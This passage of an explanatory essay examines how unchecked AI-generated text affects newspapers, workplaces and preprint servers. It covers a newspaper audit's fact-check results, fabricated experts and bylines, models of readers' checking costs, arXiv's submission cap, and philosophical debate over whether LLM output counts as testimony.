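Four of the audit's eight authors worked for Pangram, including its co-founder Bradley Emi, according to Maryland Today. A firm that sells AI detection benefits when people believe AI text is everywhere. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth objects to this conflict of interest and argues that people overlook the limits of detection software. The conflict is a good reason to want outside tests, and those by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas support the low false positive rate. The conflict matters more for how the audit presents its results. Its headline figure of 9% combines articles written entirely by a chatbot with mixed articles, some of which may contain only a few paragraphs polished with AI.

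### Counts from 2026

The researchers have since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. Their announcement on the project's website, AI News Audit (2026), does not give a new overall share, so the 2025 figure is still the best estimate for American newspapers. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) summarises a separate study that applied several detectors to more than 40,000 news articles. It also found a substantial rise in AI use, especially in local and college outlets. The machine-written text was concentrated in introductions.

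Estimates for the web as a whole are much higher. The company Graphite took a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists from a large public archive of web pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of the new articles were mainly AI-generated, and that the share had barely changed since early 2025. The sample covered all kinds of websites, including many that are not journalism. Someone who follows search results to unfamiliar sites will therefore come across far more machine-generated articles than someone who reads a newspaper.

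### Disclosure and false claims

Readers of the flagged newspaper articles were rarely told that AI was involved. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure of AI use in 193 of them. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had published a flagged article despite prohibiting its use. None of the ten reporters whose histories the researchers traced had told readers about using AI.

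An editor can check an article thoroughly without disclosing that a chatbot worded it, so a missing disclosure is weak evidence that nobody checked the article. For more direct evidence, the researchers fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one claim that was false or that the source did not support in 41 of the machine-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 32% to 51% for machine-generated articles and from 2% to 11% for human-written ones, so chance does not explain the difference.

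The clearest example comes from the *Advocate-Messenger*, which published a history of itself. According to the article, the newspaper still appeared "five days a week in print", but it appears only twice a week. Anyone who worked there could have corrected this from memory, so it seems nobody on the staff read the article carefully before it ran.

Other mistakes would have taken a little work to find. The *Santa Fe Reporter* reported that a government programme would expire in 2030, but the correct year was 2027. The *Suncoast News* quoted an official at a public meeting as saying, "We're not trying to silence anyone." The researchers could not find that sentence, or most of the article's other quotations, in the transcript. Many were close to something the speakers had said but did not use their exact words.

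A person, rather than a chatbot, may have made at least one of the mistakes on the researchers' list. The *Los Angeles Sentinel* published the claim that 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like somebody speaking at an event. If so, the newspaper repeated the speaker's mistake without checking it.

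The comparison also can't show how much of the difference the chatbots caused. Machine-generated articles appeared more often in small newspapers and on subjects such as health and technology. A newspaper with one overworked editor may publish more mistakes whether or not it uses AI, and may also be more likely to use it. The researchers don't report matching the two groups of articles by newspaper or subject. They also don't mention hiding Pangram's labels from the fact-checkers, who may have looked harder at articles they already suspected.

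These weaknesses could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the choice of newspaper and subject explained the whole gap, human-written articles in the same papers on the same subjects would have to contain false claims about eight times as often as human-written articles in general. A better test would compare human-written and machine-generated articles on the same subject from the same newspaper, with the labels hidden.

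The fact check shows that in at least 41 of the 100 machine-generated articles, any checking before publication missed a false claim. The other 59 were not necessarily checked, because an unchecked article can happen to be right. A reporter who attended a meeting does much of the checking while she writes, because she remembers who spoke and has notes of what they said. If a chatbot writes the article, somebody has to do that work separately. So the difference between 41 and 5 doesn't mean that editors check human-written articles eight times as carefully.

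Human writers still produce most of the articles with false claims because they write most of the articles. If the rates from the fact check held for the whole audit, 1,000 newspaper articles would include 52 machine-generated ones, 21 of them with a false claim, and 909 human-written ones, 45 of them with a false claim. The other 39 would be mixed, and the researchers did not fact-check any of those. An editor with limited time would find mistakes faster in the machine-generated articles, but would miss about two-thirds of the articles with mistakes by reading only those.

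### Editing without checking

Carefully edited writing may still contain claims that nobody has checked. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes a book about truth that went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet still came out with 26 quotations that did not hold up, some of which AI had made up. An editor can easily miss a false quotation if it reads well and the speaker seems likely to have said it. Finding the mistake requires checking the recording or the original page.

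High output leaves little time for checking. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person was publishing more than 50 stories a day on the business news site Quartz. In a ten-hour working day, that would leave less than 12 minutes per story to choose the subject, read the source, produce the text and check it. That may be enough time to compare a short summary with a press release, but it is too little to phone anyone.

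Short summaries can also contain mistakes. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, describes an experiment in which the *Daily Beast* had AI write 150-word summaries of news stories. A mistake got through despite the publication's safeguards.

### How unchecked text came to light

In August 2026, readers of the *Financial Times* questioned whether the writer of a guest column had used AI. The newspaper, which forbids the use of AI in writing, investigated and added a note to the column conceding that AI had been used to shorten it. According to Albergotti, the readers complained about how the column was written, not about any false claim in it. They were right about the wording, but they hadn't shown that the column was a waste of time.

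In other cases, editors evidently judged the text good enough to print and questioned the writer's identity only when dealing with payment. The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written opinion column by an author who did not exist. Its staff noticed nothing suspicious until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name, and the outlet then publicly admitted the mistake. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, notes that *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way in 2025. *Wired* and *Business Insider* both removed articles published under that name.

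People and organisations are well placed to notice when an article misquotes them. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported on the website Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF staff members who do not exist. Sarah Chen, Javier Morales and the three others had appeared over two months in articles on subjects as different as police cameras and a man missing in Japan. Readers could have checked the names against EFF's staff list, but the articles gave them no particular reason to do so.

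An invented expert can also fool human reporters. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, traced a widely quoted psychology expert to a website that sells art materials, where the therapist was the "expert in residence". Reporters at several publications had used the quotations without confirming that the expert was a real person. Their articles could have passed a test for machine wording, since the reporters may have written everything except the quotations.

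AI can also misquote real people. Tobitt reports that the *New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre in words he had never used. The quotation was an AI-generated summary of his views. Because he does hold roughly those opinions, a reader could have caught the mistake only by comparing the quotation with what he had originally said.

An article's byline may be no more reliable than the names in its text. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that Space Daily's new owner published AI-generated articles under the name of an engineer it had made up. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* that in September 2026 a journalist accused Cleveland.com, an Advance Publications site, of putting her name on an article from its AI "Express Desk" without her knowledge while she was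 on her honeymoon.

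## How does unchecked text cost readers more time than it took to produce?

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon observed that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention, a remark that Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites to introduce a mathematical model of cheap writing and slow checking. A reader who spends five minutes on one article can't spend them on another. The case against low-effort text builds on this:

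1. Readers' time is limited.
2. Writing an article used to take hours, which held down the number of articles and showed that somebody thought the subject worth the trouble.
3. A chatbot can word an article in a minute, but people read and check as slowly as before.
4. If a writer publishes an article without checking it, anyone who wants to rely on it has to do the checking.

When text takes little effort to write, work shifts from one writer to many readers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes scientific publishing as moving from a "production bottleneck" to a "verification bottleneck". It cites an experiment in which people with access to ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks in 40% less time and produced work that assessors rated 18% higher, but neither gain helps anyone else inspect the data behind a paper.

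Machine wording alone does not seem to slow readers down. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, trained a program on recordings of people's eye movements and used it to predict reading times for 496 human-written articles and an LLM's rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter and their total predicted reading times were slightly lower, although the predicted time per word was higher because the words tended to be longer and rarer. But the LLM had a complete article to work from. Someone who reads 600 words based on a single fact spends just as long as on 600 words based on a full article, and learns much less.

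### One writer or a thousand readers

The value of reading an article, in minutes, is roughly

value = p × W − r − c,

where p is the chance that the article is useful, W is what a useful article is worth to the reader, r is the reading time and c is the checking time.

Suppose an article about home insulation grants would save a reader 30 minutes of research if its claims were right, and takes four minutes to read and 20 to check. Suppose also that, if nobody has checked it, it has a 60% chance of being right, which is close to the share of machine-generated newspaper articles in which fact-checkers found nothing false. A reader who checks it herself can expect to lose six minutes (0.6 × 30 − 4 − 20 = −6), so she would do better to skip it. If the author has spent 20 minutes checking and correcting it, and this raises the chance to 95%, she can rely on it without checking and expect to gain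 24.5 minutes (0.95 × 30 − 4 = 24.5).

Suppose the article has 1,000 readers. Checking it takes the author 20 minutes. If every reader does the same check, they spend 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.

That figure is a maximum, since hardly anyone checks an ordinary article so thoroughly. But once two readers do, they have together spent more time than the author saved. If 5% of the 1,000 readers check, they spend nearly 17 hours. The other 950 trust the article without checking it, and some may apply for a grant that doesn't exist.

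Total reading time is a weaker ground for complaint. If a reporter spends ten hours on an article and 1,000 people read it for four minutes each, the readers spend about 67 hours in total, but nobody would call the article slop for that reason. Slop is popularly defined as text that takes more effort to consume than to produce. That definition only makes sense if it compares the writer with a single reader, or counts the checking that the writer left undone.

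Kuhle's model shows what happens when readers can't check everything. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. If ρ is the chance that the paper is correct, V the value of a correct paper, D the damage from relying on a wrong one and c the cost of checking, she can expect

- 0 if she ignores it,
- ρV − c if she checks it,
- ρV − (1 − ρ)D if she trusts it.

The model leaves out ordinary reading time. Checking an article is better than ignoring it when ρ, the chance that it is correct, is above c/V, and better than trusting it when ρ is below 1 − c/D. Here c is the time checking takes, V is the time a correct article is worth, and D is the time lost by trusting a wrong one. Suppose V is 30 minutes and D is 60. If checking takes 10 minutes, the reader should ignore articles with less than a 33% chance of being correct, trust those above 83%, and check the rest. If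 checking takes 20 minutes, the two limits meet at 67% and no article is worth checking.

In this model, when papers become easier to write, readers give up more to check each one, even though a check takes as long as before, because more papers compete for the same hours. As the effort of writing falls towards zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks. Readers then decide by reputation alone, so they skip papers by unknown authors and read those by famous authors without checking them.

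Reputation already strongly influenced reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only a Nobel laureate as its author, 48% when it named no author, and 65% when it named only the laureate's junior co-author.

The trend reverses if AI speeds up checking more than it speeds up writing. This is plausible for claims that a program can look up. A chatbot that compares every quotation in an article with a transcript could cut a 20-minute check to seconds, but it can't check claims that have no published source.

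### The cost of choosing what to read

Readers also spend time on articles they decide not to read. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *I Hate Wasting Time on Identifying AI Slop*, the sociologist Alex Hanna resents having to read "reams of anodyne text" to find out whether the person who prompted the machine cared about communicating anything. She distinguishes this from the useful task of asking who is speaking and why.

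If a reader needs t minutes to judge whether an article is worth reading, and a share g of articles are, she spends on average

t / g

minutes finding each good one. With one minute per judgement, that is two minutes when half the articles are good and ten when only one in ten is. Suppose a good article would give her a net gain of eight minutes once she had found it. In the second case it is no longer worth looking for, although the article itself is as good as ever. Its writer loses a reader because of what other people have published. The real cost is higher if she sometimes misjudges, because she then reads some bad articles to the end and throws out some good ones.

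### Effort as a signal

Writing used to take enough effort that a well-organised article was some evidence of a careful writer. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a difficult action can reveal a quality that others can't observe directly, provided that the action is easier for people who have the quality. For example, if half of all would-be writers were careful, and before chatbots 90% of them finished a well-organised article while only 20% of careless ones did, about 82% of finished articles would have come from careful writers. Once everyone can finish an article, that share falls to 50%, the same as among all would-be writers, so a finished article is no longer evidence of a careful writer.

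Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they addressed the particular job. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

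In that period, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely to the job and, if hired, were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26.

By 2024 the equivalent price cut had fallen to about $15. Proposals generated with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the highest-scoring ones tended to have taken less time. A high score no longer predicted five-star work, although the time spent on a proposal, which employers couldn't see, still did.

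Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid lower wages, so the cost fell mainly on good workers who could no longer show their ability. The simulation is extreme, since real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to proposals.

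Employers also received more applications, an average of 63 per job after ChatGPT, up from 29 before. Judging by their clicks, they considered about 17 of these, up from 12, so they read more applications but ignored a larger share.

Losing the signal should matter less for articles than for proposals, because a reader can judge a finished article directly, whereas an employer has to use a proposal to predict work not yet done. The exception is when readers can't easily judge an article's claims, as is often the case with scientific papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that polished prose has become a less useful sign of an author's command of a subject, and that reviewers may rely more on the author's name and institution. Kuhle's model predicts this outcome.

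### "Workslop"

Someone who receives a bad report from a colleague can't just close it, as she could a web page. Researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance", as quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025.

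According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of workers surveyed had received workslop (low-effort AI-generated work) in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to just the 40% who received workslop. The annual total is about $8.9 million for those 4,000 people, but would be more than $22 million for all 10,000.

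The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimate 15.4% of the work content they receive is workslop, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's cost figure of $186 a month. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, $186 pays for about 4.7 hours, or just over two incidents at about two hours each. If those incidents were 15.4% of what someone received, that person would get only about 15 documents and messages a month. People probably skim or delete most workslop, and the two-hour figure may describe the incidents they remember best.

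BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells leadership coaching and its summary of the findings ends by offering its own platform as the solution. Futurism reports that Kate Niederhoffer, who wrote up the survey with colleagues for Harvard Business Review, is a vice president of the company. The 40% figure is probably the most reliable, because respondents only had to remember whether something happened. But they often had to guess whether AI had produced the document. The estimates also don't show how much time they would have lost to bad reports that people wrote unaided.

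The sender of workslop may not have had much choice either. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), a follow-up to the survey, describes executives who feel pressure to make their staff use AI so that each manager can do more with fewer people. An employee who has to produce more reports in the same hours can most easily save time by checking them less.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

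Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review, and its volunteer moderators can't ignore submissions either. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who greatly exceeded it. AI has removed that limit, and the new rule is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors.

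arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about 22 for every 100 papers. Some of the growth must come from good research that AI made quicker, and arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the paper meets its standards.

Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, reports that arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. As a result, other authors' good papers can wait days or weeks.

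The limit did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its co-authors, so large teams can take turns. But one month is too short to judge the rule, which targets the most prolific submitters. Their share could fall even while the total rises.

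Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much volunteers can read. A researcher with good AI tools might finish three sound papers in a month and have to hold one back because of the submission limit. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a bad submission uses up a place that a good one could have had.

SocArXiv, a similar website for social science, turned away papers about AI models and the future of AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). It made case-by-case exceptions for empirical research on AI in society. Like arXiv's limit, the rule saved moderators' time because they could apply it without judging a paper's quality. It therefore also kept out good work, and careful authors writing on the excluded subjects had to wait or publish elsewhere.

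### "ai;dr"

Most readers don't have to read anything, and in 2026 many began to dismiss suspected AI text with "ai;dr", short for "AI; didn't read" and modelled on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) traces the phrase to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, after a developer applied it to an AI researcher's long resignation letter. Two days later, a blog post titled "ai;dr" reached the front page of Hacker News. Its argument was one question: "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?"

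Furze distinguishes "tl;dr", a judgement about how much time and effort a text will take to read, from "ai;dr", a judgement about where the text came from. Nobody put in the effort of writing an AI text, so the reader has no obligation to read it.

Readers also don't owe their time to an article that took a lot of work to write. They have reason to read it if it will be useful to them, and the writer's effort is a poor measure of that. A scholar can spend a year on a mistaken theory, while a computer can produce a useful bus timetable in a second. Voters have reason to listen to a politician's speech even if somebody else drafted it. The formula for the value of reading therefore leaves out effort, which matters only if it makes an article more likely to be useful or easier to check.

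Summaries are the clearest example of text that can save readers time even though nobody bothered to write it. Suppose a town council publishes a budget report that takes three hours to read. A resident can read a chatbot's one-page summary in five minutes and spend ten more checking the two figures that concern her against the original, which saves her two and three-quarter hours.

A summary of many articles is harder to trust, because the articles may share a mistake. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question on which careful papers each reach the right answer with probability q, independently of one another, while a share s of all papers repeat the same AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and they make up q(1 − s) of the total. A summary that reports the majority view is then correct only if this is more than half, which requires

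s < 1 − 1/(2q).

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. Above that limit, an accurate summary of the published papers will repeat the AI's mistake, and so will every reader who relies on the summary.

Furze's main objection to "ai;dr" is that readers can't see careful use of AI. A writer may supply her own notes, reject most of the chatbot's suggestions and rewrite the rest, and none of this shows on the page. Furze compares her to the people who tapped out well-known tunes in a 1990s experiment by Elizabeth Newton. The tappers expected listeners to recognise half the tunes, but listeners recognised three out of 120 because they couldn't hear the melody in the tapper's head.

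Avasthi's criticism of arXiv, for example, opens with a disclosure that Avasthi complained to Claude, had it organise the complaints into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft. Anyone who strictly followed "ai;dr" would stop there and miss its point about rejected papers.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *It's AI, so I Didn't Read* defends skipping text that seems AI-generated, arguing that if readers could mistake a person's writing for AI, it probably doesn't deserve their time anyway. This is a good reason to skip padding and empty praise, but it is unfair to people who write in a second language, because a writer with a small vocabulary can still have something to say.

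Effort can give readers evidence that a writer checked and selected the material. *there may be nobody there* argues that readers look for effort as a sign of what a person was thinking. For instance, its author wants to know why a checklist exists and which trade-offs the writer made. Someone who spends an afternoon on an article has had time to notice a wrong date. If she also chooses the three facts that matter out of 30, readers don't have to read the other 27.

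The job applications support this defence. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured proposals that showed the applicant had read the job description and understood the task, but they showed no clear preference for general qualities such as good grammar and a professional tone. They seem to have cared more about the applicant's attention to the job than about polished writing, and chatbots have made that attention harder to see.

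But the loss of this evidence does not prove that a writer was careless. In the earlier illustration, it lowered the chance that a careful writer produced the article from 82% to 50%, so a reader who rejects everything she suspects will also reject the work of many careful writers. She can also look for other evidence. If the article about insulation grants linked to the official rules, she could check it in one minute instead of 20. Reading it would then save her 13 minutes on average, even with only a 60% chance that the article is right.

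## Does it matter that no person stands behind the words?

A reader who can follow a link to the official rules doesn't have to trust whoever wrote an article about insulation grants. But most articles also contain claims she can't check so easily, such as what a caretaker said on the telephone, and for these she depends on somebody having found out. If a reporter and a chatbot happened to produce exactly the same article, though, why should she care which of them wrote the one she read?

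In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author TsviBT (2025) argues that readers should treat two identical texts differently if different processes produced them. TsviBT rejects the idea that "text screens off thought", meaning that once a reader has the text, how it was produced cannot matter to her.

### The same sentence from two writers

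For factual claims, a little probability shows why the origin matters. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the lift at the Tarn Lane footbridge is out of order. A reporter who visits the bridge will write that it is out of order 90% of the time if that is true and 1% of the time if it isn't. After reading her sentence, the resident should put the chance at

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

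A chatbot given only the fact that the bridge has reopened may produce the same sentence, but it is just as likely to do so when the lift works as when it doesn't. The resident should then still put the chance at 10%, because a sentence is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

Testimony is a statement that someone offers as true and that other people can hold her responsible for. According to TsviBT, a person who asserts something assures her listeners that she is using words in roughly the sense they expect, that the subject is relevant to them, and that she believes what she says. She also assures them that she formed the belief in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that she will answer questions about it. She stakes some of her reputation on these assurances. Her listeners keep track of how reliable she is, often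 subject by subject, so they may trust her about mathematics but not about photography. If she is wrong, she can't escape the consequences by saying that a chatbot wrote it.

Listeners also need to know where a claim started. In the essay's example, David thinks his group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve. Suppose David initially saw a 10% chance that Alice was dishonest, and that each accusation is nine times as likely if she is dishonest as if she is honest. Two independent accusations would raise the chance to 90%. Since both came from Eve, they count as one accusation and raise it only to 50%.

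LLMs learn from millions of such reports but tend not to retain who made them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, predicts that training preserves the general patterns of how people report things more consistently than a claim's source or exact wording. If so, a chatbot can more easily imitate how experts talk to newspapers than reproduce what a particular expert said.

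TsviBT wants more from writing than reliable facts, because a person's own words show how she thinks, what she is unsure about and what she may work on next. Even a mistaken attempt to express a new idea can help readers who work out what she meant. This describes well what people want from a debate on LessWrong, but someone who only wants to know whether the lift works has much less use for the writer's train of thought.

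### When to publish what a chatbot wrote

Suppose someone is deciding whether to publish a chatbot's article. If it contains something surprising that she hasn't thoroughly investigated, TsviBT says, she doesn't know that it is correct and shouldn't publish it. If she has investigated it, she could write something better herself, even by just jotting down the most interesting things she learned. If the article contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

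The advice about unchecked surprises is the most convincing, and it applies to human sources too. TsviBT admits passing on an alarming report about lead in food supplements without checking the context, which was that the levels were fine. LLMs add to the risk because they are less likely than people to respond with "I don't know". When TsviBT asked them about reproductive biology, they routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries.

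But the advice assumes that readers have to trust the publisher. A commenter on the essay imagined two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Anyone can easily verify the number. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If both turned out to be LLM output, the number would keep its value but the accounts would be worthless, whether or not anyone could have told from the wording. Most news is closer to the veterans' accounts, because a reader can't easily repeat an interview. Someone can also publish unchecked text to show what a chatbot does, because they are then claiming only that the chatbot produced it.

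The advice is more doubtful for someone who has done the checking. It assumes that anyone who understands a subject can write about it well, but one commenter objected that making a text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. A nurse who has noticed a dangerous fault in a pump may write poor English, and her hospital will be safer if she has a chatbot word the warning and then checks it. TsviBT would still prefer her own version, because her choice of words and emphasis carries information about what she thinks. Some of that information is lost when a chatbot does the wording. One doctoral student complained that a supervisor kept running the student's rough mathematical notes through an LLM and sending them back looking more academic but garbled. The nurse can reduce this loss by comparing the chatbot's version with what she meant, and some readers would find her own version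 harder to understand.

Whether a text is surprising depends on who reads it. A pharmacist learns nothing from a leaflet on which painkillers not to combine, but a patient may learn something that keeps her out of hospital. TsviBT's objection is stronger when it concerns summaries of what "everyone" thinks. Unsourced claims can pass for a consensus, and readers can't trace them to anyone who has seen the evidence. A summary that names its sources largely avoids this problem.

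### "Just give me the prompt"

Some writers also want people to publish the prompt they typed instead of the text a chatbot generated from it. A LessWrong user quotes two of these writers in *just posting some prompts*. Jacob Falkovich argues that anyone who has told a chatbot exactly what to say, to whom and why should share those instructions with other people. Byrne Hobart would rather have the prompt and get ChatGPT to write an essay suited to Hobart's own interests. The computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, quoted in *The human input is more interesting*, finds that the output has "less substance than the prompt". Alpert (2026) applies the same reasoning to work documents such as project updates, which serve partly as "proof of thought". Colleagues who want a chatbot's expansion of a short prompt can generate one themselves.

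The argument is strong when a chatbot works only from the prompt. Everything in the article about the world must then come from the prompt or the model, and the reader can use a similar model herself, so she lacks only the prompt. In the footbridge example, she could learn that the bridge had reopened from one line of the prompt instead of reading a 600-word article.

The argument that readers could make do with the prompt is much weaker when the chatbot has searched for information or the writer has revised the result over a long conversation. *just posting some prompts* allows a small test because it includes the instructions for 11 research reports, although for six of them only a specification that Claude drew up from the original prompt survives. One specification states the thesis that competition in a prisoner's dilemma (a situation in which each side gains by not cooperating) often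 benefits society, with examples such as firms that cut prices instead of forming a cartel. A reader can get the gist from that. Another prompt asks for a comparison of criminal procedure in 11 countries and lists topics such as bail and double jeopardy, but contains no information about any country's law. A reader who had only that prompt would have to generate the report again and would still need to check it.

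### Adopting a machine's words

A person who checks a chatbot's text and publishes it under her own name seems to have made its claims her own. TsviBT partly agrees that the objection to AI text gets weaker the more a human changes the text. Thinking about a text can also make it more reliable without changing it, but only if the person would have changed it if she had found a mistake.

The same text can also deserve more trust if a careful editor approved it than if a careless one did. Suppose 40 of every 100 chatbot drafts contain a false claim, about the same share as in the audit of American newspapers. A careful editor would notice the problem in 36 of those 40 and approve the other four unchanged, along with the 60 sound drafts. A draft she approves unchanged therefore has about a 6% chance of containing a false claim. An editor who skims and would notice only four of the 40 approves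 36 faulty drafts along with the 60 sound ones, so the chance is about 38%.

A post by the LessWrong author Buck shows how hard it can be to tell whose words a text contains. Buck used Claude Opus 4.1 to produce the post, then edited the output substantially. A commenter worried about its personal statements, including one about spending a lot of unsupervised time online as a teenager, because a chatbot could not have had such experiences. Buck then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, which contained the two statements the commenter had singled out, word for word. Readers of the finished post had no way of knowing that Buck had written them.

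One of LessWrong's moderators worries less about false "I" statements than about what writers imply by publishing. In the moderator's view, writers vouch that each statement is interesting and belongs in the conversation, even when it isn't their own opinion. That is a higher standard than truth. "Bridges connect communities" is true, but hardly anybody would think it worth telling a neighbour. Someone who asks an AI for 600 words and publishes them unread has vouched for perhaps 30 sentences without considering whether any of them deserves a reader's time. People who pad their own articles also vouch for sentences that aren't worth reading, but they at least have to type them.

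The essay's most disputed claims concern what LLMs lack. TsviBT wrote that no mind behind LLM text carries out investigations, runs experiments or corrects itself. A commenter replied that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, writes code, corrects its own mistakes and can look up information. TsviBT answered that the investigation that matters is the kind that produces new concepts. But the original claim was much broader, and it was already wrong about some systems in 2025.

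The case for testimony doesn't depend on this dispute. As another commenter pointed out, even if LLMs have minds, a text that one of them wrote is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Much the same would be true if she had paid a ghostwriter to expand her notes and never read the result, though few people could afford to do that because ghostwriters have always been expensive.

### Can an LLM assert anything?

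Philosophers have asked whether an LLM can itself testify. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day models can't make assertions, because asserting requires the ability to cooperate with a listener. A cooperative speaker considers what the listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for her, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a shared activity, anyone who receives this respect owes it in return, since otherwise she would be "mooching" off the other person's effort. But we don't owe a chatbot this respect, so it can't have been showing us any, which means it isn't a cooperative speaker and can't give its word.

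Anyone who thinks people owe chatbots respect will reject the argument at that point. Almotahari also grants that the conclusion depends partly on reserving the word "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, compare a human announcer with a computer that makes the same announcement over the same airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn their gate number in the same way from both, so why should only one count as asserting it? Almotahari answers that an LLM may be more like a reliable clock, which people can learn from although it doesn't tell them anything in the way a friend does. The comparison shows that a text can inform readers without being testimony. But people trust a clock because they have reason to think it keeps good time, and a chatbot's record on airport gates gives them little reason to trust it about a town's footbridge.

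*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) argues that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and it can be sanctioned by the people it deals with. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first condition. Tuning for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second. People can, however, use AI to generate what the paper calls proxy assertions, which the AI produces on a human's behalf. This describes the airport better than either side does. If the loudspeaker announces the wrong gate, passengers will complain to the airport, which chose to use the computer and can be made to pay for their missed flights.

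Theories of testimony also differ over how much a listener needs to know about a speaker. In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) gives the example of a listener who hears that the main road is closed, either from a friend who has always been truthful or from a new neighbour. Reductionists think she needs positive reasons to believe that the speaker is reliable, so she may believe the friend but not yet the neighbour. Anti-reductionists think she may believe the neighbour too, as long as she has no reason for doubt. DuVall concludes that an LLM can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but fails as an ordinary testifier on both theories and on a third that combines them. In the introduction, DuVall is more lenient, allowing that a listener can trust an LLM if she does a lot of the work herself. Both positions imply that readers should not believe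 a claim merely because a chatbot produced it.

### Is it all "bullshit"?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares enough about the truth to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

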